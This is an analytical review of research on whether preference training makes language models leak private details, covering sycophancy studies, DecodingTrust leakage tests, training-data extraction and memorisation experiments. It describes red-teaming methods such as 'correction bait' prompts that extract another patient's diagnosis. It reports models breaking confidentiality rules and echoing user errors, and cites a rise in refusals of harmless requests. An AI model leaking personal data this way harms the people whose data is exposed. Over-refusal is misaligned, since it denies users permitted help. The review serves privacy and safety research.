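Sharma and colleagues measured one kind of echo in trained models. They attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, asked assistants to analyse it and counted how often the answers repeated the mistake. Repetition became more common during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, an Anthropic model. It became less common when the same reward model picked the best of several answers from an earlier model, and a third model showed no clear trend during its training. So a reward based partly on human choices did not consistently increase repetition, even of a harmless detail.

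Whether an answer is preferred also depends on the alternative. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, although the endorsement still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Raters might similarly choose an answer that gives Keller's number over a flat refusal, but choose a friendly offer to pass on a message over either. The result of training would then depend on which discreet answers the model happened to write.

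People may also blame raters for habits that a model learned before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from before SFT to release. Before SFT, the models rarely abandoned a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with some training from SFT onward did so. SFT alone may therefore be enough to start the habit.

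There is slight evidence that reward models favor answers that protect privacy. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder (2025)* broke a reward model's internal activity into separate features and had GPT-4o describe them. One feature, which responded to themes of privacy, respect and responsible communication, was associated with answers that people preferred. But this feature could easily be detecting text that discusses privacy, which an answer can do while still revealing a phone number.

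### Do reward models and LLM judges favour personal details?

The most relevant recent measurements come from research on personalisation, or how assistants should use what they know about a user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used conversations from 50 real users and had people compare personalised answers with generic ones. People judged the personalised answer to be no better in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges mostly rated such answers as better. Several open-weight judges gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned facts about the user. Such mentions had little effect on the judgements of people or GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave lower scores to answers that contained them.

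This counts against the idea that people simply like to see their details repeated. But the details were things like a user's job or a liking for bullet points. Mentioning those rarely answers the question, whereas Keller's number is what the caller asked for.

LLM judges can also miss personal information that is out of place. In *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), judges read a user's past conversations and decided whether a new answer had used that history properly. The researchers had deliberately written some answers to use a detail from the history where it didn't apply. Four open-weight judges caught between 29.5% and 70.5% of these errors, and the one that caught the most also wrongly flagged 24.6% of the correct answers. The errors led to bad advice but did not reveal anything to an outsider, so the rates may not apply to leaks.

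LLM judges and people can differ widely on other traits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog (2025)* reports that LLM judges preferred sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, while people were split roughly evenly. A model trained on an LLM judge's scores could therefore learn to repeat personal details even when human raters would not have rewarded it for doing so.

### Four possible reasons for preferring an echo

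Ziegler and colleagues favoured the explanation that raters prefer copied text because it is easy to check, and their accuracy counts fit this well. But they proposed it after seeing the results, and neither summary project varied how hard checking was while keeping everything else the same. Ease of checking may also matter less for a phone number than for a summary, since a rater without the clinic's record has nothing to check the digits against.

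An answer that uses the prompt also looks responsive. In Zhang, Guo and Li's survey, 64 people passed over a leak that they later recognised as harmful, and 56% of them said they liked the amount of detail in the agent's draft. Li and colleagues explain the rise in disclosure they measured by saying that comparisons make a model more compliant with requests, which also relies on the idea that such answers look responsive. The personalisation study comes closest to testing this idea, and it found that mentioning personal facts had little effect.

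The rater is usually not the person a disclosure would harm. If Keller's number gets out, for example, the rater loses nothing. The survey gives mixed evidence on whether people care less about other people's secrets than their own. Participants tended to rate disclosures about other people as less harmful than disclosures about themselves. Yet their messages included 57% of the listed details about their own money troubles, 38.5% of those about a patient's recovery and only 5% of those about another job candidate's trauma. The situations differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of whose secret it was.

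Finally, guidelines may not mention privacy. Stiennon and colleagues' instructions for comparing summaries list essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Their separate scoring guide capped accuracy at 5 out of 7 for any summary that added something absent from the post, and gave higher coverage scores to summaries that included the post's important information. Raters had no reason under either set of criteria to mark down a private detail. That was sensible for public Reddit posts, but the same criteria would favour disclosure in a summary of a medical record.

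None of these studies gave the same pairs of answers to raters with and without a privacy instruction, so whether such an instruction changes their choices remains untested. There is good reason to expect that it would, because people often recognise leaks when asked about them. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked raters directly whether an agent's message leaked sensitive information. Pairs of raters agreed 78.4% of the time, though on examples chosen because they contained leaks. In the survey, 85 of the 300 participants rejected the agent's draft on privacy grounds. After the researchers pointed out the disclosures, 216 belonged to groups that saw harm in at least some of them.

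Raters would still disagree if they were given a privacy instruction. Another 80 participants rated none of the listed details as harmful, even after reading who would receive the information and whose privacy was at stake.

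## A controlled comparison: prompt secrets before and after preference training

Li and colleagues tested four open models before and after preference training and found that leaks of private details from the prompt rose by 12% on average. Most of the rise came after PPO or DPO rather than after SFT. Because the training comparisons came from human raters, this is the most direct evidence that preference training increases in-context disclosure. But the experiment can't show whether the models became more willing to give out a phone number or better at finding it in the prompt. In newer models, disclosure rose for some kinds of request and fell for others.

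### Four models at each stage of training

Three of the models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, belong to Pythia, a family of open models that share a design and training procedure. The fourth, Llama-7B, was included to check whether any trend held in another family. All four started as text predictors with no fine-tuning.

The training data was about 100,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used to analyze raters' choices. Li and colleagues first ran SFT on the chosen answers, then ran PPO and DPO separately on the resulting model. They tested every version.

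PPO and DPO work quite differently, so a rise under both is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm. Testing the SFT models separately also shows how much of the change came before preference training.

The comparison is less useful across models of different sizes, because the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 200 times higher for PPO on the smallest model than on the two largest. If a larger model changed less, the lower learning rate could be the reason.

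Li and colleagues also did not test a version given the same amount of extra training but with the raters' choices shuffled or reversed. PPO and DPO each made three more passes through the data, so some of the change after SFT might come from the extra training itself. If the raters' choices are responsible, reversing them should change disclosure in the opposite direction.

### A privacy rule followed by a request

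The leakage test came from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a large collection of tests first run on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the phone-number version, a system message says that phone numbers are private and that the model should not reveal them. The user then lists four people's names and numbers and asks for one person's number. In the example Li and colleagues print, the model gives the number.

The test covers 18 types of personal data, including email addresses, passwords, passport numbers and credit card numbers. Each model received 1,800 prompts, 100 for each type. The names and email addresses come from a public archive of emails from Enron, an American energy company, and most of the other details are random.

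*DecodingTrust* also has versions in which the prompt includes example exchanges. Without examples, GPT-3.5 leaked phone numbers, passwords and several other types of personal information, though it did better at protecting Social Security numbers. GPT-4 protected all 18 types tested. When the prompt included three examples of the assistant giving out the information, both models leaked every type. Li and colleagues used only the version without examples.

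Unlike in the clinic call, the person asking for the number in this test has just supplied it, so the answer tells them nothing new. *DecodingTrust* treats the test as a stand-in for a shared conversation in which someone else asks later, but nothing in the prompt indicates a new person. The test therefore measures whether a model obeys a confidentiality rule, but it can't show whether the model recognises someone who shouldn't have the information.

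The scoring also misses some leaks, because *DecodingTrust* counts a leak only when the model gives the correct person's details. A model that answers with one of the other three numbers has also broken the rule, but its answer counts as safe. A model can therefore score worse just by making fewer mistakes.

### How large was the rise?

The 12% is an average over the four models and the two algorithms. Li and colleagues don't say whether it is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, and they show the rates for individual models only in a bar chart without printed values.

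Their other results suggest that it is relative. They report a 31% improvement on a test of moral judgement, where the average error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The two drops average 17.5 points, which is 31% of the starting rate. They also report a 150% increase in a bias score that can't exceed 1, which makes sense only as a relative figure.

If the 12% is relative too, a model that leaked in 50% of cases before training would leak in 56% afterwards. That multiplies the odds of disclosure by 1.27, much less than the factor of 58 produced by a 60–40 split among raters in the theoretical examples. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 50.6–49.4 split would produce this change at the optimum. But the training was probably nowhere near the optimum, so we can't infer the raters' actual preferences from this result.

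Li and colleagues report that SFT also clearly harmed privacy, but they attribute most of the increase in leakage to PPO and DPO. Unlike privacy, bias and truthfulness got worse mainly during SFT. The larger increase in leakage from PPO and DPO counts against the idea that imitating helpful answers had already taught the models to leak.

The error bars cover five runs, apparently of the test, not the training, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the models were retrained. The models produced three answers to each prompt, and the paper doesn't explain how these were combined into one leakage rate. If a prompt counts as a leak when any of its three answers reveals the secret, the reported rates are higher than the chance that a single answer does.

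### Tracing the rise to training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to identify which training examples had caused the changes. Their method estimates an example's influence, meaning how the loss on a test case would change if that example counted for slightly more in training. For a training example $z$ and a test case $z'$, the standard formula is

$$I(z,z') = -\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

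Each $\nabla L$ is a gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves. If the two gradients point in similar directions after accounting for this curvature, learning from $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$, and the influence is negative.

Computing this directly is infeasible because the Hessian of a model with seven billion parameters has about 49 quintillion entries. Li and colleagues instead used an approximation called DataInf.

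1. They took the difference between each model's weights before and after fine-tuning and compressed it into small matrices, because DataInf is more accurate when fewer parameters have changed.
2. For each test prompt, they paired the model's answer from before a training stage with its answer from after it.
3. They chose a loss to match the stage. For SFT this was the ordinary text-prediction loss, and for DPO it was the DPO loss. PPO has no direct link from a comparison to the chatbot's weights, so they used the reward model's loss on the comparisons instead.
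4. They divided each example's influence by the largest in the set, averaged the results and reversed the sign.

The resulting contribution score lies between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the training examples tended to push the model in the direction it actually moved. The scores for privacy were:

| Model | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.011 | 0.097 | 0.105 |
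| Pythia-6.9B | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.124 |
| Llama-7B | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.074 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, PPO or DPO scores higher than SFT. The exception is DPO on the smallest Pythia model. Li and colleagues say this agreement with the leakage results supports their attribution method.

I would put less weight on it than that.

The scores come from different losses, and in PPO's case from a different model, so 0.124 for DPO and 0.040 for SFT aren't on a common scale. Dividing by the largest influence also makes the average sensitive to outliers. If the largest influence doubled, every other example's score would halve. A score of 0.124 means that the average comparison pushed towards the observed change about an eighth as strongly as the most influential one, not that the data caused 12.4% of the rise.

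The theoretical justification for the method is also weak here. Li and colleagues rely on their loss functions being convex, meaning that they have a single valley. The losses are convex as functions of a model's output scores, but the formula uses a neural network's weights, and the losses are not convex as functions of those.

The privacy example that they single out contains no secret at all. A user asks how to keep information private on the internet. The chosen answer lists the kinds of personal information found online, while the rejected one advises against publishing anything without being certain that it is safe. It is easy to see why this comparison might not teach discretion, but less easy to see why it would teach a model to break an explicit rule. (Li and colleagues suggest that developers could remove such examples, but they didn't try it.)

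Li and colleagues blame the helpfulness data in particular, but they report only overall scores and a few hand-picked examples. It would have been more useful to average the scores separately for helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which they could have done with their method to test this claim.

### More predictable answers

Another possible contributor is that training made the models' answers less varied. Li and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. For Llama-7B, perplexity fell from 6.38 before fine-tuning to 6.10 after SFT, then to 5.72 after PPO or 5.94 after DPO. The Pythia models showed the same pattern.

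They suggest that this narrowing makes behaviour less trustworthy when the preference data doesn't match the goal well. The argument is incomplete for privacy because they measured perplexity on the toxicity test, where models continue provocative sentences. Narrowing could also reduce leaks, since a model that refuses 70% of the time would tend to refuse more often if it became more predictable.

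The timing doesn't fit very well either. In the smallest and largest Pythia models, at least three quarters of the fall in perplexity happened during SFT, but most of the rise in leakage came later.

### More willing, or better at finding the number?

A model leaks the right number only if it decides to answer and then copies the correct entry from the prompt. The leakage rate is therefore

$$\text{leakage} = \text{willingness} \times \text{accuracy}$$

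where willingness is the share of prompts on which the model tries to answer, and accuracy is the share of those attempts that give the right number. Suppose a model tries to answer 80% of the time and is right in 75% of its attempts. It leaks in 60% of cases. If training raises its accuracy to 84% and leaves its willingness alone, it leaks in 67.2% of cases. That is a 12% relative increase, the same as the reported average, from a model that is no less discreet than before.

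Small models have room to improve at recalling information from a prompt. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of paired items followed by distracting text, then asked for the partner of one item. Without fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B each answered correctly about 32% of the time. Adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran raised this to 75% and 60%, respectively. The models therefore often held the information needed for the right answer without producing it, and fine-tuning might plausibly help them use some of it.

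The same study also contains evidence against this explanation. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, failures fell from 194 out of 400 before fine-tuning to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. If nearly all of the improvement in Li and colleagues' models also came from SFT, better recall would have raised leakage mainly at that stage, but they found the larger rise afterwards. Their prompts were also easier, with four short entries immediately before the question, so accuracy may already have been high. However, OLMo-2 was trained with a different, more modern recipe, so this evidence is only suggestive.

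Running the same 1,800 prompts with a system message that allows the model to share the information would have separated the two explanations. In the example above, disclosure under the privacy rule rises from 60% before preference training to 67.2% after it. If disclosure with permission rises from 75% to 84%, accuracy explains the whole increase. If it stays at 75%, the model has become worse at following the rule.

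The control would also show whether the rule had any effect. Pythia and Llama-7B began as text predictors with no training in obeying system messages. If a model gives out the number equally often with and without permission, the test measures only its ability to answer questions about a short list.

Li and colleagues' explanation, that the models comply more with recent requests, is also untested, though part of it would be easy to check. If models favour whatever they were told most recently, putting the privacy rule after the request should reduce leakage. In the prompt they show, the rule comes first.

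They expect similar trends in larger models because, they say, *DecodingTrust* suggests that larger models aren't inherently more trustworthy. But on this test, GPT-4 leaked nothing without examples, while the weaker GPT-3.5 leaked several types of data. The eight commercial models that Fairoze and colleagues tested also refused every direct request. A result from models that readily give out a number when asked may therefore be weak evidence about current ones.

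### Evidence from newer checkpoints

The closest thing to a replication is *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026), which tested Apertus v1.5, an open Swiss model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it with SFT, then RLVR, then DPO, and published a checkpoint after each stage.

The set-up is much closer to the clinic call. The system prompt describes a service such as a hospital's patient portal, identifies the logged-in user and includes three people's records. A rule allows the assistant to give personal data only to the person it concerns. The user then asks for someone else's social security number and diagnosis. The set-up includes 90 of these direct requests, across five kinds of service and six languages.

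Another 270 requests used what the paper calls a correction bait. The user states a false detail and asks the assistant to correct it. In the clinic, this would be a caller who says that Ruth Keller's number is 555-0199 and asks the assistant to fix it if it's wrong. The share of requests that led to a leak was:

| Model and stage | Direct request | Correction bait |
|---|---|---|
| 8B after SFT | 30% | 71% |
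| 8B after RLVR | 29% | 82% |
| 8B after DPO | 26% | 97% |
| 70B after SFT | 24% | 84% |
| 70B after RLVR | 32% | 96% |
| 70B after DPO | 4% | 95% |

Only the direct requests resemble Li and colleagues' test, and they don't reproduce its result. On average, DPO made little difference to the 8B model, and it cut the 70B model's leak rate by 28 points. After DPO, the 8B model's leak rate on direct requests varied with the language of the rule, from 3% in French and 7% in German to 67% in Italian. Rewording the Italian rule didn't remove the problem.

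The bait results more closely resemble Li and colleagues' finding, but only in the 8B model, where leaks rose by 11 points after RLVR and by about 14 more after DPO. In the 70B model, the whole rise came from RLVR, which uses no raters. When the prompt explicitly banned correcting other people's details, leaks in the 8B model still rose from 64% after SFT to 93% after DPO.

Better recall doesn't seem to explain the rise in the 8B model. Otroshi Shahreza also asked yes-or-no questions about whether a person had a particular diagnosis. The 8B model answered 96% correctly after SFT and 93% after DPO, so it could already read the diagnoses before DPO. Over the same stages, leaks from the diagnosis version of the bait rose from 64% to 98%. The yes-or-no questions provide the ability check that Li and colleagues' experiment lacks, at least for diagnoses. The results suggest that training made the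 model more prone to correct people.

None of this is evidence against human raters, however, because language models judged the answers used for DPO. For the 8B model, a judge scored 12 answers to each prompt for helpfulness alone, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. The 70B model also trained on pairs scored for truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, which might help explain why it became so much better at refusing direct requests.

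The model may also have improved because it learned to refuse anything that looked suspicious, which would include a request for someone's diagnosis but not a request to correct a typing error. Apertus's developers found that the 70B model's refusal rate for harmless requests that resembled harmful ones rose from 2.9% after SFT to 67.6% after the later training, mostly during DPO. Leaks can therefore fall without the model understanding privacy any better. Li and colleagues' test has the reverse problem, because leaks can rise without the model being any more willing to disclose.

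Otroshi Shahreza ran another test that comes close to the missing control. It added an exception to the rule, allowing a person's registered representative to receive their data. The 8B model gave the data to registered representatives in 56% of cases after SFT and 62% after each of RLVR and DPO. It gave the data to unregistered users in 51% of cases after SFT, 53% after RLVR and 49% after DPO. So the model hardly distinguished between the two groups at any stage, and there is no sign that DPO made it more likely to give data to unregistered users. The gap between the groups widened slightly, but this could easily be chance, since each stage had only 90 requests from registered representatives and 180 from others.

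Training that doesn't use human comparisons can shift disclosure by much more than the 12% that Li and colleagues found. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used a version of the *DecodingTrust* test to compare ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason step by step. When the prompt included three examples of refusing, the chat models leaked in 22% of cases on average. Models given SFT on written-out reasoning leaked in 83%, while models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model leaked in 5%.

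Rewards for completing a task can have a similar effect. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studied research agents, whose web searches can reveal private information. Training for task success increased leakage in models from all three families tested (Qwen, Gemma and OLMo). Raters who prefer helpful answers may contribute to leakage, but a model can also learn to disclose more from a reward that involves no raters.

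## Memorisation experiments: private text that is no longer in the prompt

The evidence that preference training leaks secrets is much weaker when the secrets aren't in the prompt. In the most direct test, Pappu and colleagues trained a reward model to favour file paths containing people's names. The model they then trained with reinforcement learning reproduced none of those paths, while a model fine-tuned on the same text reproduced half of them. Other experiments have made private text leak, including by training directly on preference pairs and by rewarding a model for recalling harmless facts, but none has shown that human ratings cause models to reproduce memorised text.

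### Telling memory from a good guess

A model that correctly completes a line from its training data may have memorised the line or may just be good at guessing. If a line of code begins "range(10", for example, any competent model will close the bracket. Counterfactual memorisation distinguishes memorisation from good guessing by comparing a model that saw the example in training with one that didn't.

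A training example $x$ consists of an opening $x_p$ and a remainder $x_t$. A model $f_1$ is trained on data that includes $x$, and a control model $f_2$ is trained on the same data without $x$. The model $f_1$ has counterfactually memorised $x$ if it continues $x_p$ with $x_t$ and $f_2$ does not. For example, if a model trained on the clinic's call transcripts completes "Ruth Keller's number is" with 555-0142, and a model trained without her transcript doesn't, the number came from the transcript.

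Pappu and colleagues also count near copies. They use edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, divided by the length of the longer string. With $d$ for this distance, an example counts as memorised if

$$d(f_1(x_p),\, x_t) \le 0.1 \quad \text{and} \quad d(f_2(x_p),\, x_t) > 0.1$$

They compare the target with every stretch of the output of the same length and keep the smallest distance. Otherwise, extra text after a perfect copy would increase the distance and obscure the match. In one of their examples, the output began with an exact copy of the target and continued for several more lines, which gave a distance of 0.82 before this correction and 0 after it.

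The experiments used a single control model that had seen none of the test data, because training a separate control for every example would have taken far too much compute. They excluded targets shorter than ten tokens. They also excluded examples whose prompt already contained something close to the target, so that copying from the prompt would not be counted as memorisation.

The test can still miss leaks because it checks only the output the model produces when it picks the most probable token at each step. A secret that appears in one of every twenty random samples might never show up. The test can also count a longer text as a match even when a short secret inside it is wrong. In an 80-character line, all seven digits of Keller's number could be wrong and the distance would still be only 0.09.

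### Teaching a reward model to favour private file paths

Gemini Ultra, a Google model, wrote 6,554 short Python programs for cryptographic tasks. Pappu and colleagues used the 2,992 that opened a file for a privacy test. In 1,489 of these, they replaced the file's path with one of 100 invented paths that resembled personal data, such as /User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX, and labelled the completions as good. They kept the original paths in the other 1,503 and labelled those as bad. They used the remaining 3,562 programs to test recall of ordinary code, with a random line from each as the target, and labelled them all as good.

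The researchers chose the labels themselves, without human raters, to give the private paths the best chance of getting through the reward. The experiment is therefore a demanding test of that route, but it doesn't measure what raters prefer.

They trained a reward model on these labels and some other code, then used it to train Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) on the openings of the same programs. They used a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, with a KL penalty. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model directly on the programs, and they separately trained two Gemma models on them with IPO.

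| How the text entered training | File paths reproduced | Ordinary code reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning, Gemini Nano-1 | 50% | 17.6% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning, Gemini Nano-1 | 0% | 0.9% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 0.6% | 19.5% |

The reward model had clearly fitted the labels. It scored the paths with names far above the others, whereas a reward model with no training on these programs scored the two groups about the same. Even so, the model trained on the fitted reward model's scores never completed a program with the right path. The theory predicts this, because a reward can't reinforce a string that the model never writes.

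Another possible explanation is that the KL penalty prevented memorisation. When the researchers weakened the penalty by cutting $\beta$ to 0.005, the model collapsed and answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. The ordinary code was all labelled good, and 40–50% of its lines were comments, so the reward model had probably come to associate comments with a high score. The researchers then trained a reward model on the file-path programs alone and kept the penalty weak, but they still found no clear case of memorisation.

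I find the collapse as informative as the zero. The model already wrote comments often, so the reward had something to reinforce. Any model can also copy a phone number from its prompt, so a reward could teach the clinic's assistant to read out whatever number it finds there without teaching it Keller's number.

IPO reproduced about 20 times as much ordinary code as RLHF did, and Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is the safer way to use sensitive preference data. The file-path results support this conclusion much less strongly, because IPO reproduced only 0.6% of the paths. The paper doesn't explain why IPO memorised so much code and so few paths. The IPO runs also used a different model, Gemma, so the gap between IPO and RLHF may not be due to the algorithm alone.

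The single control model may also have inflated the rates for IPO and direct fine-tuning. The same model wrote all the programs, and several of the printed examples import the same library, legitimate_crypto. Training on thousands of such programs could make a model better at completing ones it had never seen, and a control without that training wouldn't reveal that improvement.

Very few reward-model examples turned up in any of the further tests either. The researchers tried a larger reward model, trained the much larger Gemini Pro, and added another code dataset and two collections of ordinary text. One of those collections, hh-rlhf, is the closest the experiment comes to human preference data, but it contained no planted secrets.

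### What reward models do memorise

The reward model's own memory matters too, because its scores shape everything the chatbot learns. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this on two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and COMMUNITY. A reward model doesn't write text, so they adapted the definition to its choices. For each comparison, they calculated

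$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{held out})$$

where "correct" means scoring the person's chosen answer higher. If a reward model gives the right choice a 90% probability after training on a comparison and 60% otherwise, the memorisation score is 0.3. The researchers trained the reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data, so that each comparison was in training for 20 runs and held out for five. They held out all of a person's comparisons together, so that the reward model couldn't learn someone's tastes from their other choices.

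The reward models mostly memorised comparisons in which the person had strongly preferred one answer, where memorisation should be least necessary. The models also picked up incidental details of how each dataset was collected. In PRISM, where 21 chatbots wrote the answers, the strongest influence on memorisation was which chatbot had written each answer. In COMMUNITY, comparisons from people with at most a secondary education had high memorisation scores, and nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment.

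None of this is private text, and a reward model that favours one chatbot's style can't reveal a patient's phone number. But one result on PRISM is relevant to disclosure from the prompt. The reward models easily predicted that people would prefer an answer that complied with the request, but had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal. Suppose a rater chooses the answer that withholds Keller's number. A reward model with this weakness might learn to score that answer highly but still score disclosure higher when the next caller asks about another patient. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test this. Their main reward models had only a billion parameters, though a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

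### Secrets memorised before preference training

A number that entered the weights earlier, during SFT on call transcripts for instance, is a more serious problem. To test this, Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the programs, then gave it reinforcement learning with a reward model that had never seen them. They repeated the reinforcement learning with three strengths of KL penalty:

| Stage | File paths reproduced |
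|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 54.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 54.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 46.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, $\beta$ = 0.005 | 12.6% |

Recall fell as the penalty weakened, but even under the weakest penalty the model reproduced about one path in eight.

With ordinary code, by contrast, 43–47% of the 319 examples that the model had memorised by the end of fine-tuning survived reinforcement learning, whatever the strength of the penalty. The paper's abstract states that memorised examples remain memorised "in the majority of cases", which is true of the file paths under the two stronger penalties but not of the code. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists as an open question whether the properties of the data can predict which memories survive.

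Reinforcement learning did not increase recall in any of these runs. It either preserved or reduced the model's recall of secrets learned during fine-tuning. For the clinic, the harmful step would be fine-tuning on the transcripts, and the danger of preference training would be that it failed to remove what the model had memorised.

Weakening the KL penalty is a poor remedy because the penalty also keeps the model useful. *ParaPO* (2025) describes a more targeted approach, which uses DPO with preference pairs chosen to discourage recitation. The method finds passages that a model can recite from its pre-training data, has each one paraphrased, and trains the model to prefer the paraphrase to the original. It doesn't use human ratings either, but it shows that whether preference training encourages or discourages recitation depends on the pairs.

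### Can reinforcement learning make a model recite its training questions?

During reinforcement learning, the model also processes the training prompts, often many times. Pappu and colleagues tested whether it had memorised them by supplying the first 50 tokens of a prompt and checking whether the model produced the next 50. Under the weakest penalty, it had memorised fewer than 0.5% of prompts after 70 passes through the data. In another run, raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled the share of prompts memorised after 14 passes. Gemini Pro memorised slightly more than the smaller model, but still under 1%.

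These rates are low, but they could still matter at scale. If a company trained on a million user prompts, 0.5% would be 5,000 of them.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found clearer signs of this kind of memory. They studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model made by training Qwen 2.5 with PPO to solve maths problems. They generated 100,000 texts from the released model and searched its public training data for matches. Some of the texts contained a training question word for word, followed by the model's reasoning and the right answer. The method needs more control over the model's input than closed models normally allow.

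Barbero and colleagues also compared how probable each training question was before and after PPO. Many became more probable, and some rose about a millionfold, from roughly $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. If those probabilities apply to the researchers' sampling method, a set of 100,000 samples would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of containing a given question of this kind before PPO and a 63% chance afterwards.

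They found this surprising, because PPO rewards answers and has no term that raises the probability of questions. They do not identify the mechanism. I would not call it memorisation yet, because they report the change for training questions only. Training on thousands of maths problems may make every problem of that style more probable, including ones the model was not trained on. Some of the questions could also have been in Qwen 2.5's pre-training data. Comparison with a control model trained on similar questions would settle this, and the counterfactual definition of memorisation requires it.

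Although the algorithm was PPO, the reward in this experiment was a check on the final answer, and no human ratings went into it.

The two groups also measured memorisation differently. Barbero and colleagues argue that edit distance misses most of what a model has retained. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model computes from texts, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They counted a generated text as memorised if its embedding similarity to a training example was at least 0.95 out of 1. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice maths question from its SFT data but changed some of the wrong options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, but the edit-distance similarity was 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that, across the SFT data, string matching would miss at least nine-tenths of what embeddings find.

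Embeddings are a sensible measure if the worry is that a competitor could copy valuable training data. Barbero and colleagues showed that a model trained on the extracted data did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data. For personal data, though, the exact characters matter. "Ruth Keller's number is 555-0199" would have an embedding very close to that of the true sentence, but it wouldn't reveal her number. Pappu and colleagues therefore didn't necessarily miss nine-tenths of the leaks.

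The questions reproduced word for word count as copies under either measure, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Both groups found that reinforcement learning can make a model memorise some prompts well enough to recite them. Pappu and colleagues showed this was rare in their models, while Barbero and colleagues give examples and changes in probability rather than a rate.

### Rewarding harmless facts brings out real email addresses

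The experiments described above tested for memorised text from fine-tuning or later training. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning can bring out personal data that a model memorised in pre-training, even if the reinforcement learning data contains none.

The researchers trained three released chat models with RLVR on 1,052 short factual questions, such as the birthday of a little-known person. An answer earned full reward if it contained the correct string. The questions included no email addresses. Before and during training, the researchers asked the models for the addresses of 200 people in the Enron archive. They had removed addresses with an obvious pattern, such as first name, dot, last name, because a model could guess those. They used five wordings of the request,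 with ten samples each, and reported the highest recall. They also asked the models, without naming anyone, to list any Enron addresses they knew.

| Model | Recall of the 200 addresses | Real addresses listed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

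DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 31 of the 200 addresses before training and 74 after. Its refusal rate didn't change, so greater willingness to answer can't explain the rise. Greater willingness might explain some of the smaller rises in the two Qwen models, which refused less often after training. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed roughly level in the plotted training run, so a developer who checked only refusals and general ability could miss the change.

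To check whether the models were inventing plausible addresses, Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked them for the addresses of 100 fictional people. Recall of these decoys stayed at zero throughout training. This is a rather easy test to pass, because each decoy address combined a fragment of the name with a two-digit number, which a model would rarely guess. Real addresses that use a nickname, for example, might be easier to guess even after the obvious patterns are removed. The free lists are more convincing evidence that DeepSeek-V3.1 wasn't just making more guesses, because about 82% of the addresses it listed were real both before and after training.

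The researchers' explanation is that practice at retrieving rare facts gives a model better access to other things in its memory. This would account for the contrast with the file paths, whose recall fell most when the KL penalty was weakest. Zhang and Mireshghallah used no KL penalty, yet recall went up. In the file-path experiment, the reward had nothing to do with the memorised text, so the model could drift away from that text without losing reward. Zhang and Mireshghallah rewarded recall, though only of other facts. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this account of the contrast is only a hypothesis.

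*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that reinforcement learning can change access to a memory more than the memory itself. The researchers measured how much information about the right next token a simple classifier could extract from a model's internal activity, and how much of it the model's own output layer used. More passes of SFT increased both quantities for training examples relative to other examples. The researchers also tested two auditing methods that use reinforcement learning to make a model reconstruct its training data. These methods mainly changed how much of the information the output layer used. With the stronger method, the model's predictions got worse overall but worsened less on training examples, where the right token was about 20% more probable than if predictions had worsened as much as on other examples. However, these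 rewards directly targeted the training text, which was not the case for the harmless facts.

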